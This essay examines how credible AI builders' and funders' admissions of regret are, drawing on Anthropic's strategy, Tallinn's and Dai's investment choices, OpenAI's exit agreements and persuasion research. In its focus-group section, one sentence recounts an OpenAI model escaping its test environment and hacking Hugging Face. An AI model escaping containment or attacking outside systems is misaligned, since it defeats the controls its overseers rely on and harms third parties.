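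The popular version of the argument, in which a careful builder keeps out a careless one, applies better to a job than to an industry. If a laboratory with one vacancy hires Glover's scientist, it has to turn everybody else away, but there is no fixed number of AI companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind carried on after Anthropic opened, and Musk started xAI two years later. Anthropic may have won customers and researchers that a less careful company would otherwise have had, but it mostly joined its rivals rather than replacing them.

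Amodei's own argument relies more on influencing other companies, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that others can copy them, and its reputation helps it recruit. Amodei asks candidates who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This may well be true, but Amodei is not a neutral observer, and only the other companies know why they changed.

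Parfit's draft includes a case that fits Anthropic's position better than the flat valley does. Two people each choose between A and B. The result is best if both choose B, second-best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. Someone who expects the other person to choose A should therefore choose A too. Parfit calls the outcome where both choose A a lower peak, because either person would make things worse by switching alone, even though both choosing B would be a higher peak.

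Anthropic could be right to race as carefully as possible if its rivals will race anyway, even though everybody would be better off if all the companies held back. To escape this race, the companies would need to agree to hold back, or at least give each other reason to expect restraint. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed something like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree, with government support, on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

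Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He argues that a pause would buy time and show China that America was serious about negotiating. He would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far the race would continue if one side stopped. Even if Anthropic could not prevent powerful AI from being built, governments might be able to.

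### Tallinn's defense of investing

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major funding round, defended the investment in a public exchange in 2025. He said critics often wrongly assume that AI would not have happened, or would have come much more slowly, without his money, when prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. If he had not invested, he wrote, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at an even better valuation. As he understood it, the founders had not wanted those investors' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

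According to the page for *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), an interview with another early investor on the venture capital podcast 20VC, 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned Anthropic down. That is hard to reconcile with "no trouble", although investors enjoy telling stories about successes that others missed, and 22 firms are only part of the market. Tallinn may be right that other people would eventually have supplied the money, but if they had taken six months longer, part of his effect was to save Anthropic that time.

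Tallinn described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. The policy is a hedge, because if AI advances quickly, his shares gain value and he has more to give when he thinks safety work needs it most. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives much of his money, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He said about half his giving did not appear in the fund's public list.

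The main practical weakness of Tallinn's policy is that he could not easily sell shares in a private company. He admitted that it "does not work too well" if dangerous AI arrives very soon, because the money might still be tied up. Anthropic did not sell shares to the public until November 2026, more than five years after the round he led.

Another participant asked whether the safety work that Tallinn's money supported had made up for the extra competition it encouraged. Tallinn agreed that this was an open question and wrote, "Sign uncertainty sucks," meaning that he could not be sure whether his effect was good or bad. He was conceding much more than doubt about the size of his effect. An investment that is certain to do some good is worth making even if the amount is unknown, but one that is equally likely to do the same amount of good or harm has an expected benefit of zero.

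Tallinn also tried to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest, and said he did not see it as "obviously better". That is a reply to people who are certain he did harm, but it is far from showing that he did good.

### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose 1998 proposal for digital money influenced Bitcoin, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, which valued the company at about $1 billion. By the time he discussed the decision in 2025, Anthropic was planning a round at a $170 billion valuation.

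Dai mainly wanted to avoid signaling that another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He noted that the company had invited several people from the AI safety community to invest, apparently because their participation would amount to an endorsement. He also did not want to contribute personally to work that he thought increased extinction risk, and he worried that owning shares would bias him in Anthropic's favor. He recalled that investors like him would have had no vote, because a manager would have held the group's voting rights.

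One commenter replied that Dai's money would have been trivial beside everyone else's, so he could have invested and said publicly that it was not an endorsement. This is the usual excuse applied to a small shareholder. It does not address Dai's concerns about bias and personal involvement, which don't depend on how much difference his money would have made.

Someone else answered that early investors are much harder to replace than later ones, and that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because safety advocates seemed to endorse it. Investors who criticized the company might also lose the chance to invest again. Tallinn partly agreed. He wasn't sure, but thought Anthropic might have recruited more easily by pointing to investors who shared its concerns. He said this signal had made him hesitate before investing. A small check from a respected person could therefore matter more as an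 endorsement than as money.

### Choosing as if for everyone

Tallinn denied that his money had sped up AI, but he admitted that critics had a fair point if he should choose as though deciding for everybody in his position. He called this the perspective of functional decision theory (FDT). According to FDT, a decision results from a way of reasoning that other people may share, so a person should choose as if deciding for all of them. If the founders of the ten companies all reasoned alike, each would compare a world where all ten build with a world where none does, so none could say that their choice made no difference.

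Tallinn used the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies for a whole group instead of single acts. He said his own policy resembled those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, which suggests that at least a small group of funders reason in similar ways.

He gave Dai's refusal as an example of this kind of thinking, but Dai disagreed. Dai, who had helped develop a closely related theory, said he was still very confused about how to apply such theories in practice. He suspected that different people's decisions have very little of the connection these theories require, because people differ in their tolerance of risk, their moral views and their opinions of a company's leaders. Each person might really be choosing only for copies of themselves in other possible universes. Dai preferred ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

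Another commenter put the objection more concretely, saying that someone who refuses to invest because of FDT can't count on investors who have never heard of FDT to refuse too. Others thought a partial resemblance between two people should still matter, though nobody worked out how much.

Dai is probably right about the market as a whole. A venture capitalist who dismisses extinction risk will not stay out because Tallinn reasons that he himself should. But safety-minded funders knew each other and could have acted together by talking, without relying on an unusual theory. One participant suggested that they should have agreed not to help start another AI company, while admitting that they would have lost influence over Anthropic as well as any profits. If Tallinn and his friends had made such a pact, Anthropic would have had to rely much more on investors like those who turned it down.

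### Paul Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, tried to quantify his own effect. He did early technical work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which they will prefer. Training then adjusts the model to give answers that the second network rates highly. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT.

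In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano largely defended the work. He argued that researchers have to try simple ways of making AI do what people want before they can study how those ways fail, and that more ambitious proposals would need many of the same techniques. He acknowledged that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable and so might hasten dangerous systems. But he thought the effect was small, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it became valuable.

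In a footnote he added later, Christiano made a wild guess that he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, but not the top ten. He put his effect at a few tenths of a percent of progress over the period, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He did not consider this a major harm, because people were doing so little about AI risk in 2018 that they would not have made much use of the extra days.

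Amodei makes a similar argument about 2023, when he thought AI models were too simple for a pause to teach researchers much. Both men may be right about research. But Amodei also says society needs time to decide how to use AI, and governments could have begun that work with the models available then.

One commenter thought Christiano's defense undermined itself, because his work did no good if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and made AI more dangerous if they would not have. Christiano replied, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He thought most science and engineering has mainly this kind of effect, and that an early start could let safety researchers move on to harder problems before RLHF made much money for anyone.

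The reply is sound as long as a builder treats costs and benefits alike. He can't discount the harm because somebody else would have done the work and then take full credit for the benefits. Christiano had a reason to treat the two somewhat differently, but he also admitted that starting early had brought smaller benefits than he expected. Most of the follow-up work did not succeed on models of GPT-3's size or smaller, so researchers could have waited. Christiano had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than it needed.

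Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, thought Christiano had badly underestimated the harm. In Habryka's view, RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor, GPT-3. ChatGPT had then started a race between Google and Microsoft, which he compared to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. He also doubted that other companies had been about to develop RLHF. Apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, he knew of no leading lab that had set up its own system for it.

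Christiano credited most of ChatGPT's success to a stronger underlying model and a free, simple chat page. People had not noticed how good language models had become, and he expected them to notice by the time GPT-4 appeared. Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept an increase of that size. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen weeks.

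A partial test came in early 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine that behaved aggressively toward users and appeared to have had little or no RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that companies could not easily have made a good product without RLHF. Others in the discussion replied that Microsoft might have trained its chatbot badly.

Christiano thought his critics were wrong to focus on RLHF. He said the bigger argument against his impact was that people worried about safety had helped train language models at all. RLHF was only a small part of that work.

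## Money, contracts and loyalty

Wei Dai refused Anthropic shares partly because he expected owning them to bias him in the company's favor. Most frontier lab employees accept that risk because the labs pay them partly in shares. Until 2024, OpenAI also discouraged criticism by threatening to take back the shares of people who left without promising to keep quiet.

### Vesting and locked-up shares

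A company that pays in shares usually promises them when it hires someone and hands them over gradually, on a vesting schedule. Many schedules include a minimum period of service, and an employee who leaves before it ends gets none of the shares.

Suppose a lab promises a researcher $4.8 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years, and the share price stays the same. The researcher earns $100,000 in shares each month, but how much they can keep if they leave in the first year depends on the minimum time they must work before any shares vest.

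| Minimum period | Leaves after 4 months | Leaves after 11 months | Leaves after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $0 | $0 | $1.2 million |
| 6 months | $0 | $1.1 million | $1.2 million |
| None | $400,000 | $1.1 million | $1.2 million |

Under the 12-month rule, a researcher who becomes alarmed in the eleventh month can collect $1.2 million by waiting a few weeks before resigning. Twelve months was the industry standard until recently. OpenAI cut its minimum to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was dropping the requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company wanted to encourage new employees to take risks. The change also reduces how much money a worried newcomer would give up by quitting.

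Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private. Employees can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. OpenAI also decided when its staff could give shares away. According to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, the company held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 and then none for several years, which frustrated current and former employees. After a company goes public, a lock-up period typically stops insiders from selling for several more months.

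Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the company's public offering and lock-up. He still wrote online that frontier labs were overvalued and that OpenAI's value might fall by 50% after the offering (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*). That fall would cost him about $350,000, so locked-up shares don't stop everyone from speaking publicly. But Ho was giving former colleagues financial advice. He had no objection to the technology, and his new company sells training data to the same labs.

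### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employee who resigns normally keeps vested shares and loses unvested ones. OpenAI threatened to cancel departing employees' vested shares, or make them impossible to sell, unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a person to criticize a company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the practice to 2017 or earlier. The agreements lasted for life and made signers personally liable, without limit, for any damage they later did to OpenAI's finances or reputation.

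The agreement also forbade people to acknowledge that it existed, as Kelsey Piper reported at Vox in May 2024, in an article quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Outsiders who noticed that former employees never criticized OpenAI therefore could not know that they had promised not to. People who expect to face such a contract can get around the secrecy, but only if they have already published a "canary", a statement that they have signed no secret agreement, which they take down if they sign one.

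Confidentiality agreements are more common than non-disparagement agreements and easier to defend. They stop people from revealing what they learned inside a company, such as an unreleased model's design. Non-disparagement agreements also cover opinions based on public information. Most admissions by founders and funders contain no secrets. Hinton revealed nothing about Google when he said that AI might outsmart people within 20 years. But a founder bound by an agreement like OpenAI's might not dare to say that their own company was making the danger worse.

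### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, left in the spring of 2024 and refused to sign. TIME estimated that the shares at stake were worth about $2 million. After a user called simeon_c suggested on the forum LessWrong that donors should repay some of his loss, Kokotajlo replied that he thought the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. If both estimates are right, the family had about $350,000 left.

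Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to be able to criticize OpenAI in the future, and he was giving up most of his wealth to keep that freedom. He was not yet sure what he would want to say, and he was "a bit scared of media attention". The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still limited what he could say.

One participant in the discussion asked whether Kokotajlo might have done more good by signing the non-disparagement agreement and giving the money away. Another answered that someone who has signed such an agreement with a major AI company should probably not lead an AI safety organization, so Kokotajlo's freedom was worth more than the shares. Others thought that donors should fund a lawsuit instead of repaying him. Repaying one person helps others only if they hear about it and expect the same treatment, while a court ruling against OpenAI would have protected everyone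 who had left.

### OpenAI's reversal in 2024

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024, three days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, announced that they were leaving. The next day Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision, Getahun reported for Business Insider. Vox then published documents Altman had signed in April 2023 to set up the company that held OpenAI's shares. According to Business Insider, they gave that company almost unlimited power over the shares. Altman may have signed them without reading them closely, but he can't easily blame someone else for the terms. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

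On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not canceled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. The company told CNBC (2024) that it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". It also released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where OpenAI had promised not to criticize them either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

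The exception probably matters more for founders than for anyone else. An ordinary engineer with a week to sign a standard form is unlikely to get a promise in return, while a founder with a lawyer might. Founders, whose admissions would attract the most attention, may therefore be the most likely to remain bound.

Kokotajlo's shares were safe under the new policy. He did not know that when he refused, so his decision is still good evidence of how much he valued being able to speak.

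Like OpenAI, Anthropic asked some departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they could not disclose, though it is not known to have threatened vested shares. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged the practice and said the company would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the labs knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments, so employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account.

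The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested shares. They should set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They should let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets. Finally, companies should not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information after other channels have failed, though the signatories agreed that employees should use the anonymous channel first once a good one exists.

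Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current frontier lab employee who gave his name. OpenAI had by then promised not to take back vested shares, but a current employee also had a salary, unvested shares and working relationships to lose. Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom worked for a frontier lab, endorsed the letter.

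### Whistleblower laws

The letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity. Many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal, so an employee who reported them might have had no protection.

California has since filled part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. But the act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety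 incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, not to a newspaper.

From August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules cover breaches of its AI Act. They protect both current and former workers, including those who go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. However, the person must be reporting a breach of the law, a limitation criticized in the 2024 letter.

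Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. It would cover employees generally, not only those with safety duties, and would protect reports of dangers that break no existing law. Employers could not use contracts to make employees waive these rights.

All these measures would help an engineer who discovers that a model is dangerous and wants to tell a regulator. They would do much less for a founder who wants to say that starting the company was a mistake, because that is an opinion about the past, not a report of a danger or a crime. Funders such as Tallinn are not employees, so the terms of their contracts matter more to them than any whistleblower law.

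### Ilya Sutskever

The best-known regret expressed by an OpenAI founder was about an attempt to restrain the company. On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted with three other directors to remove Altman as chief executive. On Monday he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and loved "everything we've built together" (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

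By then, more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, a board member, also signed it and later voted to bring Altman back.

The staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been preparing a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Employees' vested shares were often worth millions of dollars, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. An employee who expected to sell $2 million in shares that winter could have ended up with nothing if the company collapsed.

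However, money doesn't fully explain the letter. Microsoft had assured OpenAI's employees of jobs, so they had somewhere to go. The board had given them almost no explanation for firing a popular chief executive, which even people with no shares might have objected to. Those with private doubts were under pressure to sign with everyone else. It is therefore hard to tell from a signature whether a person feared for their savings, trusted Altman or did not want to stand out.

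Sutskever also faced personal pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anna Brockman, the wife of his co-founder Greg Brockman, wept and pleaded with him at the office to change his mind. Greg Brockman had quit in protest at Altman's removal, and Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding.

Sutskever's regret looked different once he had to testify in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, covers a 52-page memo about Altman in which Sutskever included screenshots as evidence. He also said in the deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. At the trial in May 2026, he said he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).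 He also testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI, according to the website of the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

Sutskever had spent a year on his case against Altman, and people do not usually abandon such a case in three days. He most likely still believed it in November 2023 and regretted what acting on it had done to OpenAI. His post is consistent with this, because he never wrote that the board had been wrong about Altman. Many readers still took the post as support for Altman, and Sutskever did not correct them. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AI under its leaders, including Altman. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a rival lab.

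He also kept his OpenAI shares. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) reports that he gave that figure when Musk's lawyer asked him at the trial what they were worth. The stake made him one of the company's largest individual shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation*. His testimony about Altman could have hurt the value of those shares, which is a reason to believe it. But he gave it as a witness under oath, so it shows what he thought without showing that he would have volunteered it.

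### What people gave up and what they kept

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the AI race. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, which first reported on his shares. He had worked there for four months, and employees had to stay for six before any shares vested. His first shares would have vested in about November, when Anthropic went public. On an even four-year schedule, they would have been an eighth of his grant, and he also gave up the chance to earn the rest.

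Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which gives him a financial interest in how people respond to his statement. The shares might gain value if it led customers or researchers to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, but they would probably lose value if it led governments to slow down every frontier lab.

Tallinn has a similar conflict on a much larger scale. He kept his stake in Anthropic to fund safety work with the proceeds, and in December 2026 he called for a halt that would probably reduce the stake's value.

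| Person | Role | Gave up or risked | Kept | Left | Spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Founder, DNNresearch | A job he planned to retire from anyway | Proceeds of the 2013 sale to Google | May 2023 | May 2023 |
| Brian Acton | Founder, WhatsApp | $850 million in stock grants | Perhaps $3.6 billion | 2017 | 2018 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Funder, Anthropic | Some of the stake's value, if governments do as he asks | The stake | Never on the staff | From April 2023 |
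| Ilya Sutskever | Founder, OpenAI | His position at OpenAI | About $7 billion in OpenAI shares | May 2024 | Under oath, 2025 and 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Employee, OpenAI | About $2 million in vested shares, at risk until OpenAI's reversal | The shares, in the end | Spring 2024 | May and June 2024 |
| Jacob Coxon | Employee, Anthropic | Shares due to start vesting in two months | OpenAI shares | September 2026 | September 2026 |

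The two employees risked the most relative to what they had. Acton gave up more than 400 times as much money as Kokotajlo risked, but that was less than a fifth of Acton's fortune, while Kokotajlo's shares were most of what his family owned.

### Once rich, or once free

Builders may wait to voice regret until they are free to speak, because employees can't criticize their employer without losing their jobs and a contract may bind them even after they leave. People who distrust these admissions often say, more harshly, that builders develop a conscience once they are rich.

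The timing of Hinton's statements is evidence against the cynical reading, that people speak out once they have made their money. He received his share of Google's $44 million in 2013 and said nothing similar for ten years. The charitable reading, that people speak out once they are free to, fits better because he spoke on the day his departure became public. But he had changed his mind only a few months earlier, so he would have had little to say in 2015 even if he had been free to speak.

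Tallinn fits neither reading well. He had his Skype fortune long before he invested in Anthropic, and he was never an employee who needed permission to speak. Soon after the labs declined to sign the pause letter, he announced that his plan had failed, so the timing seems to depend on events in the industry. Acton was rich by 2014 and had left Facebook by 2017, but he waited until 2018 to speak out, when public anger at the company was at its height.

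Kokotajlo and Coxon are the clearest exceptions to the cynical reading, because both acted while their money was still at risk. But they were employees who joined after others had built the company, so we can't learn much about founders from them. Sutskever is an exception to the charitable reading. He left his job in May 2024 and had billions of dollars, yet he gave his full account of Altman only when a court case required it. He may have signed a mutual agreement or preferred not to fight with former friends.

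Dates alone usually can't show whether someone kept quiet for the money, because people tend to get the money and the freedom to speak at about the same time. An engineer might leave on the day her last shares vest and criticize the company a week later. She may have waited for the money. But she may also have been unable to speak while she worked there, or needed savings before she could risk a lawsuit or the loss of future jobs, or only begun to have doubts in her last month.

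The same fortune can reward a builder for staying quiet while the company grows and later let them criticize the company without worrying about income. Two people with the same wealth and timing could have opposite motives.

A better test would change people's freedom to speak without changing their wealth. OpenAI came close to running one in May 2024, when it released most former employees from their agreements and let them keep their shares. Five former OpenAI employees signed the "right to warn" letter by name 12 days later, which suggests that the contracts had kept some people from speaking out. The evidence is not strong, because the letter's organizers may have started work before the release, and Piper's articles had made criticism of OpenAI newsworthy. Most of the people OpenAI released have said nothing critical since. They may have had no complaints or still wanted the company's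 value to rise.

Records made before a person was rich or free to speak would be more useful than dates. One such record is Sutskever's 52-page document, which shows that he distrusted Altman while still at OpenAI and publicly loyal to him. Few founders write down their doubts at such length, and Sutskever discussed his under oath only because Musk sued.

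## Why audiences believe or doubt an admission

People who hear an admission on the news rarely know what shares the speaker holds or what contracts they signed. They have to judge it by who is speaking, what they expect that person to say and how good the argument sounds. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1960s, though mostly on subjects unrelated to AI.

### Speakers who argue against their own side

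In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave students a newspaper interview with either a criminal or a respected official, who argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. The criminal persuaded nobody when he asked for leniency, which would have benefited him, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he asked for stricter courts. Rozenberg Quarterly's textbook chapter *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the study to illustrate that people seem more trustworthy when they have nothing to gain from what they say.

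Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) studied how listeners reach such a conclusion. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their experiment. Subjects read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or slowly and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor argued for the environmental side in a speech. Subjects were told different things about whether he had past ties to industry or to environmentalists, and whether he was addressing the company's workers or an audience of environmentalists and tourist businesses.

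When the lawyer had an environmental background, subjects thought he was sincere but suspected that his past had distorted his view of the facts. Wood calls this a knowledge bias. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, subjects thought he was insincere, which she calls a reporting bias. He was more persuasive when his position went against his background or his audience's views, because subjects then concluded that the facts had convinced him.

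Listeners may doubt a founder who praises their own company because the founder may have spent years among people who agree with them and has shares to protect. Neither would explain criticism of the company, so listeners have less reason to doubt it unless they think of another motive.

Wood expected audiences to look for another explanation for a speaker's position if they strongly disagreed with it. Someone who finds a position unacceptable is unlikely to believe that the facts forced anyone to adopt it. If she was right, a founder's warning about human extinction will do least to persuade people who think the idea is absurd, since they will find it easier to believe that the founder wants publicity. Wood also noted that earlier experiments had not always found that speakers were more persuasive when they took an unexpected position.

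In *The convert as a credible communicator*, Levine and Valle (1975) gave subjects the same message against alcohol from either a reformed drinker or someone who had never drunk. Subjects rated the reformed drinker as more persuasive, and more so if he had been an extreme drinker than if he had drunk about as much as they did. By analogy, a regretful founder might be more convincing than a lifelong critic, and a famous founder more convincing than a minor one.

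Columbia Business School's *Former Skeptics Can Be Your Best Spokespeople* warns that converts become less credible if they attack their old group too much, and advises them to keep some of their original identity. Hinton did this when he left Google and praised its conduct, whatever his reasons.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that people believe because an insincere person would be unlikely to pay its price. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a founder is sincerely worried about AI. If 90% of sincere founders would give a worried interview, but so would 60% of insincere ones, the interview raises the chance of sincerity only to 60%:

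0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

Now suppose the founder resigns and gives up a fortune. If 30% of sincere founders would do that and only 3% of insincere ones, the chance that this founder is sincere rises to 91%. Most sincere founders in this example would not resign, so staying is only weak evidence of insincerity.

A speaker's sacrifice, however large, shows only that they mean what they say. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to be able to criticize OpenAI, which is excellent evidence of sincerity, but people have also made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

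### Mark Lynas and genetically modified crops

Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops before changing his mind and explaining in a 2013 speech why he now supported them. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) used video of the speech to test whether a change of mind makes a speaker more credible or makes the argument seem better. In spring 2017, 727 American adults each watched one of three randomly assigned excerpts. They then answered questions about GM food and rated Lynas's credibility and the strength of his arguments on seven-point scales.

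| Excerpt | Length | Content | Credibility compared with advocacy | Argument strength compared with advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 1 min 30 s | The benefits of GM crops | – | – |
| Conversion | 1 min 23 s | His old objections, then the benefits | +0.02 | +0.28 |
| Conversion with reasons | 3 min 15 s | The same, plus how he changed his mind | +0.13 | +0.28 |

Viewers rated Lynas's arguments 0.28 points stronger when he said he had changed his mind, but differences in how honest or expert they found him were too small to distinguish from chance. Each extra point of argument strength went with an attitude to GM food that was 0.53 units more favorable, so the increase in argument strength corresponded to a shift of about 0.15 units (0.28 × 0.53), a fifth of the typical spread in people's attitudes. Explaining how he had changed his mind more than doubled the length of the video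 but did not make his arguments seem any stronger.

In a summary from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where he had worked, Lyons attributed the message's effect to its two-sided form, which presents old beliefs and then refutes them. The experiment did not include a speaker who used this form but had never changed their mind, so we can't tell whether viewers responded to a convert or just to someone who answered the obvious objections. Bengio's 2023 essay has the same form. It lists the arguments that once reassured him and explains why they no longer do.

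The finding about credibility is weaker than it looks. The comparison group watched the advocacy excerpt, which introduced Lynas as a supporter of GM crops who had written two books on climate change. When asked, 54% of the group said he had changed his mind. Many had apparently guessed that he was a convert, which would hide any credibility he gained by being one. Viewers also gave their opinion of GM food before they rated the arguments, so some may have called the arguments strong because they already agreed.

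Lyons and colleagues note that their result conflicts with an earlier experiment by Dutton (1973). There, speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position seemed more trustworthy and changed more opinions than those who supported their organization's position. Lynas risked friendships and standing among environmentalists, but nobody told viewers how much he had lost by changing his mind. Someone who resigns from a frontier lab may have more in common with the speakers who abandoned a comfortable position than with Lynas.

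Lynas also moved from opposing a technology to supporting it, which brought him closer to the scientific consensus. Founders who come to fear AI move in the opposite direction, on a question where scientists disagree. Lyons and colleagues warn that such messages might work differently.

### Experiments on AI warnings

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a repentant AI founder with any other speaker. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest. It describes focus groups in late July in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they were responding as they listened. They heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

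For the August groups, Engagious replaced Musk, Altman and Amodei with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They stopped treating catastrophic risk as scaremongering. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, including adding an acknowledgment that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the change. Musk, Altman and Amodei were still running AI companies and had not renounced them, so the groups provide little evidence about how people would respond to Hinton.

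Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether the messenger matters in a much larger and better controlled experiment. They gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short text about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, a negative text lowered people's expectations by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a journalist. A positive text raised them by about 20 points with either source. Across many questions, the messenger affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. But readers had no reason to be surprised by either messenger's claims, and surprise is what made the criminal and the mayoral candidate persuasive.

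A live speaker with a good argument can change people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from AI that develops unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject beforehand tended to change most. With a starting median of 50%, this audience was already unusually worried, and because the survey covered only one event, it could not separate the speaker's effect from the argument's.

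### Alarm as advertising

Many people believe that companies warn about AI to make it sound powerful. They reason that a product that might end the world must be worth a lot of money, and that a company that fears its own product seems responsible as well as advanced. In 2021 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and turns them into threats.

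Listeners believed the criminal who argued for stricter courts because stricter courts would hurt him. But if they think alarm helps a founder raise money, they will treat the founder's warning as something a founder would say anyway.

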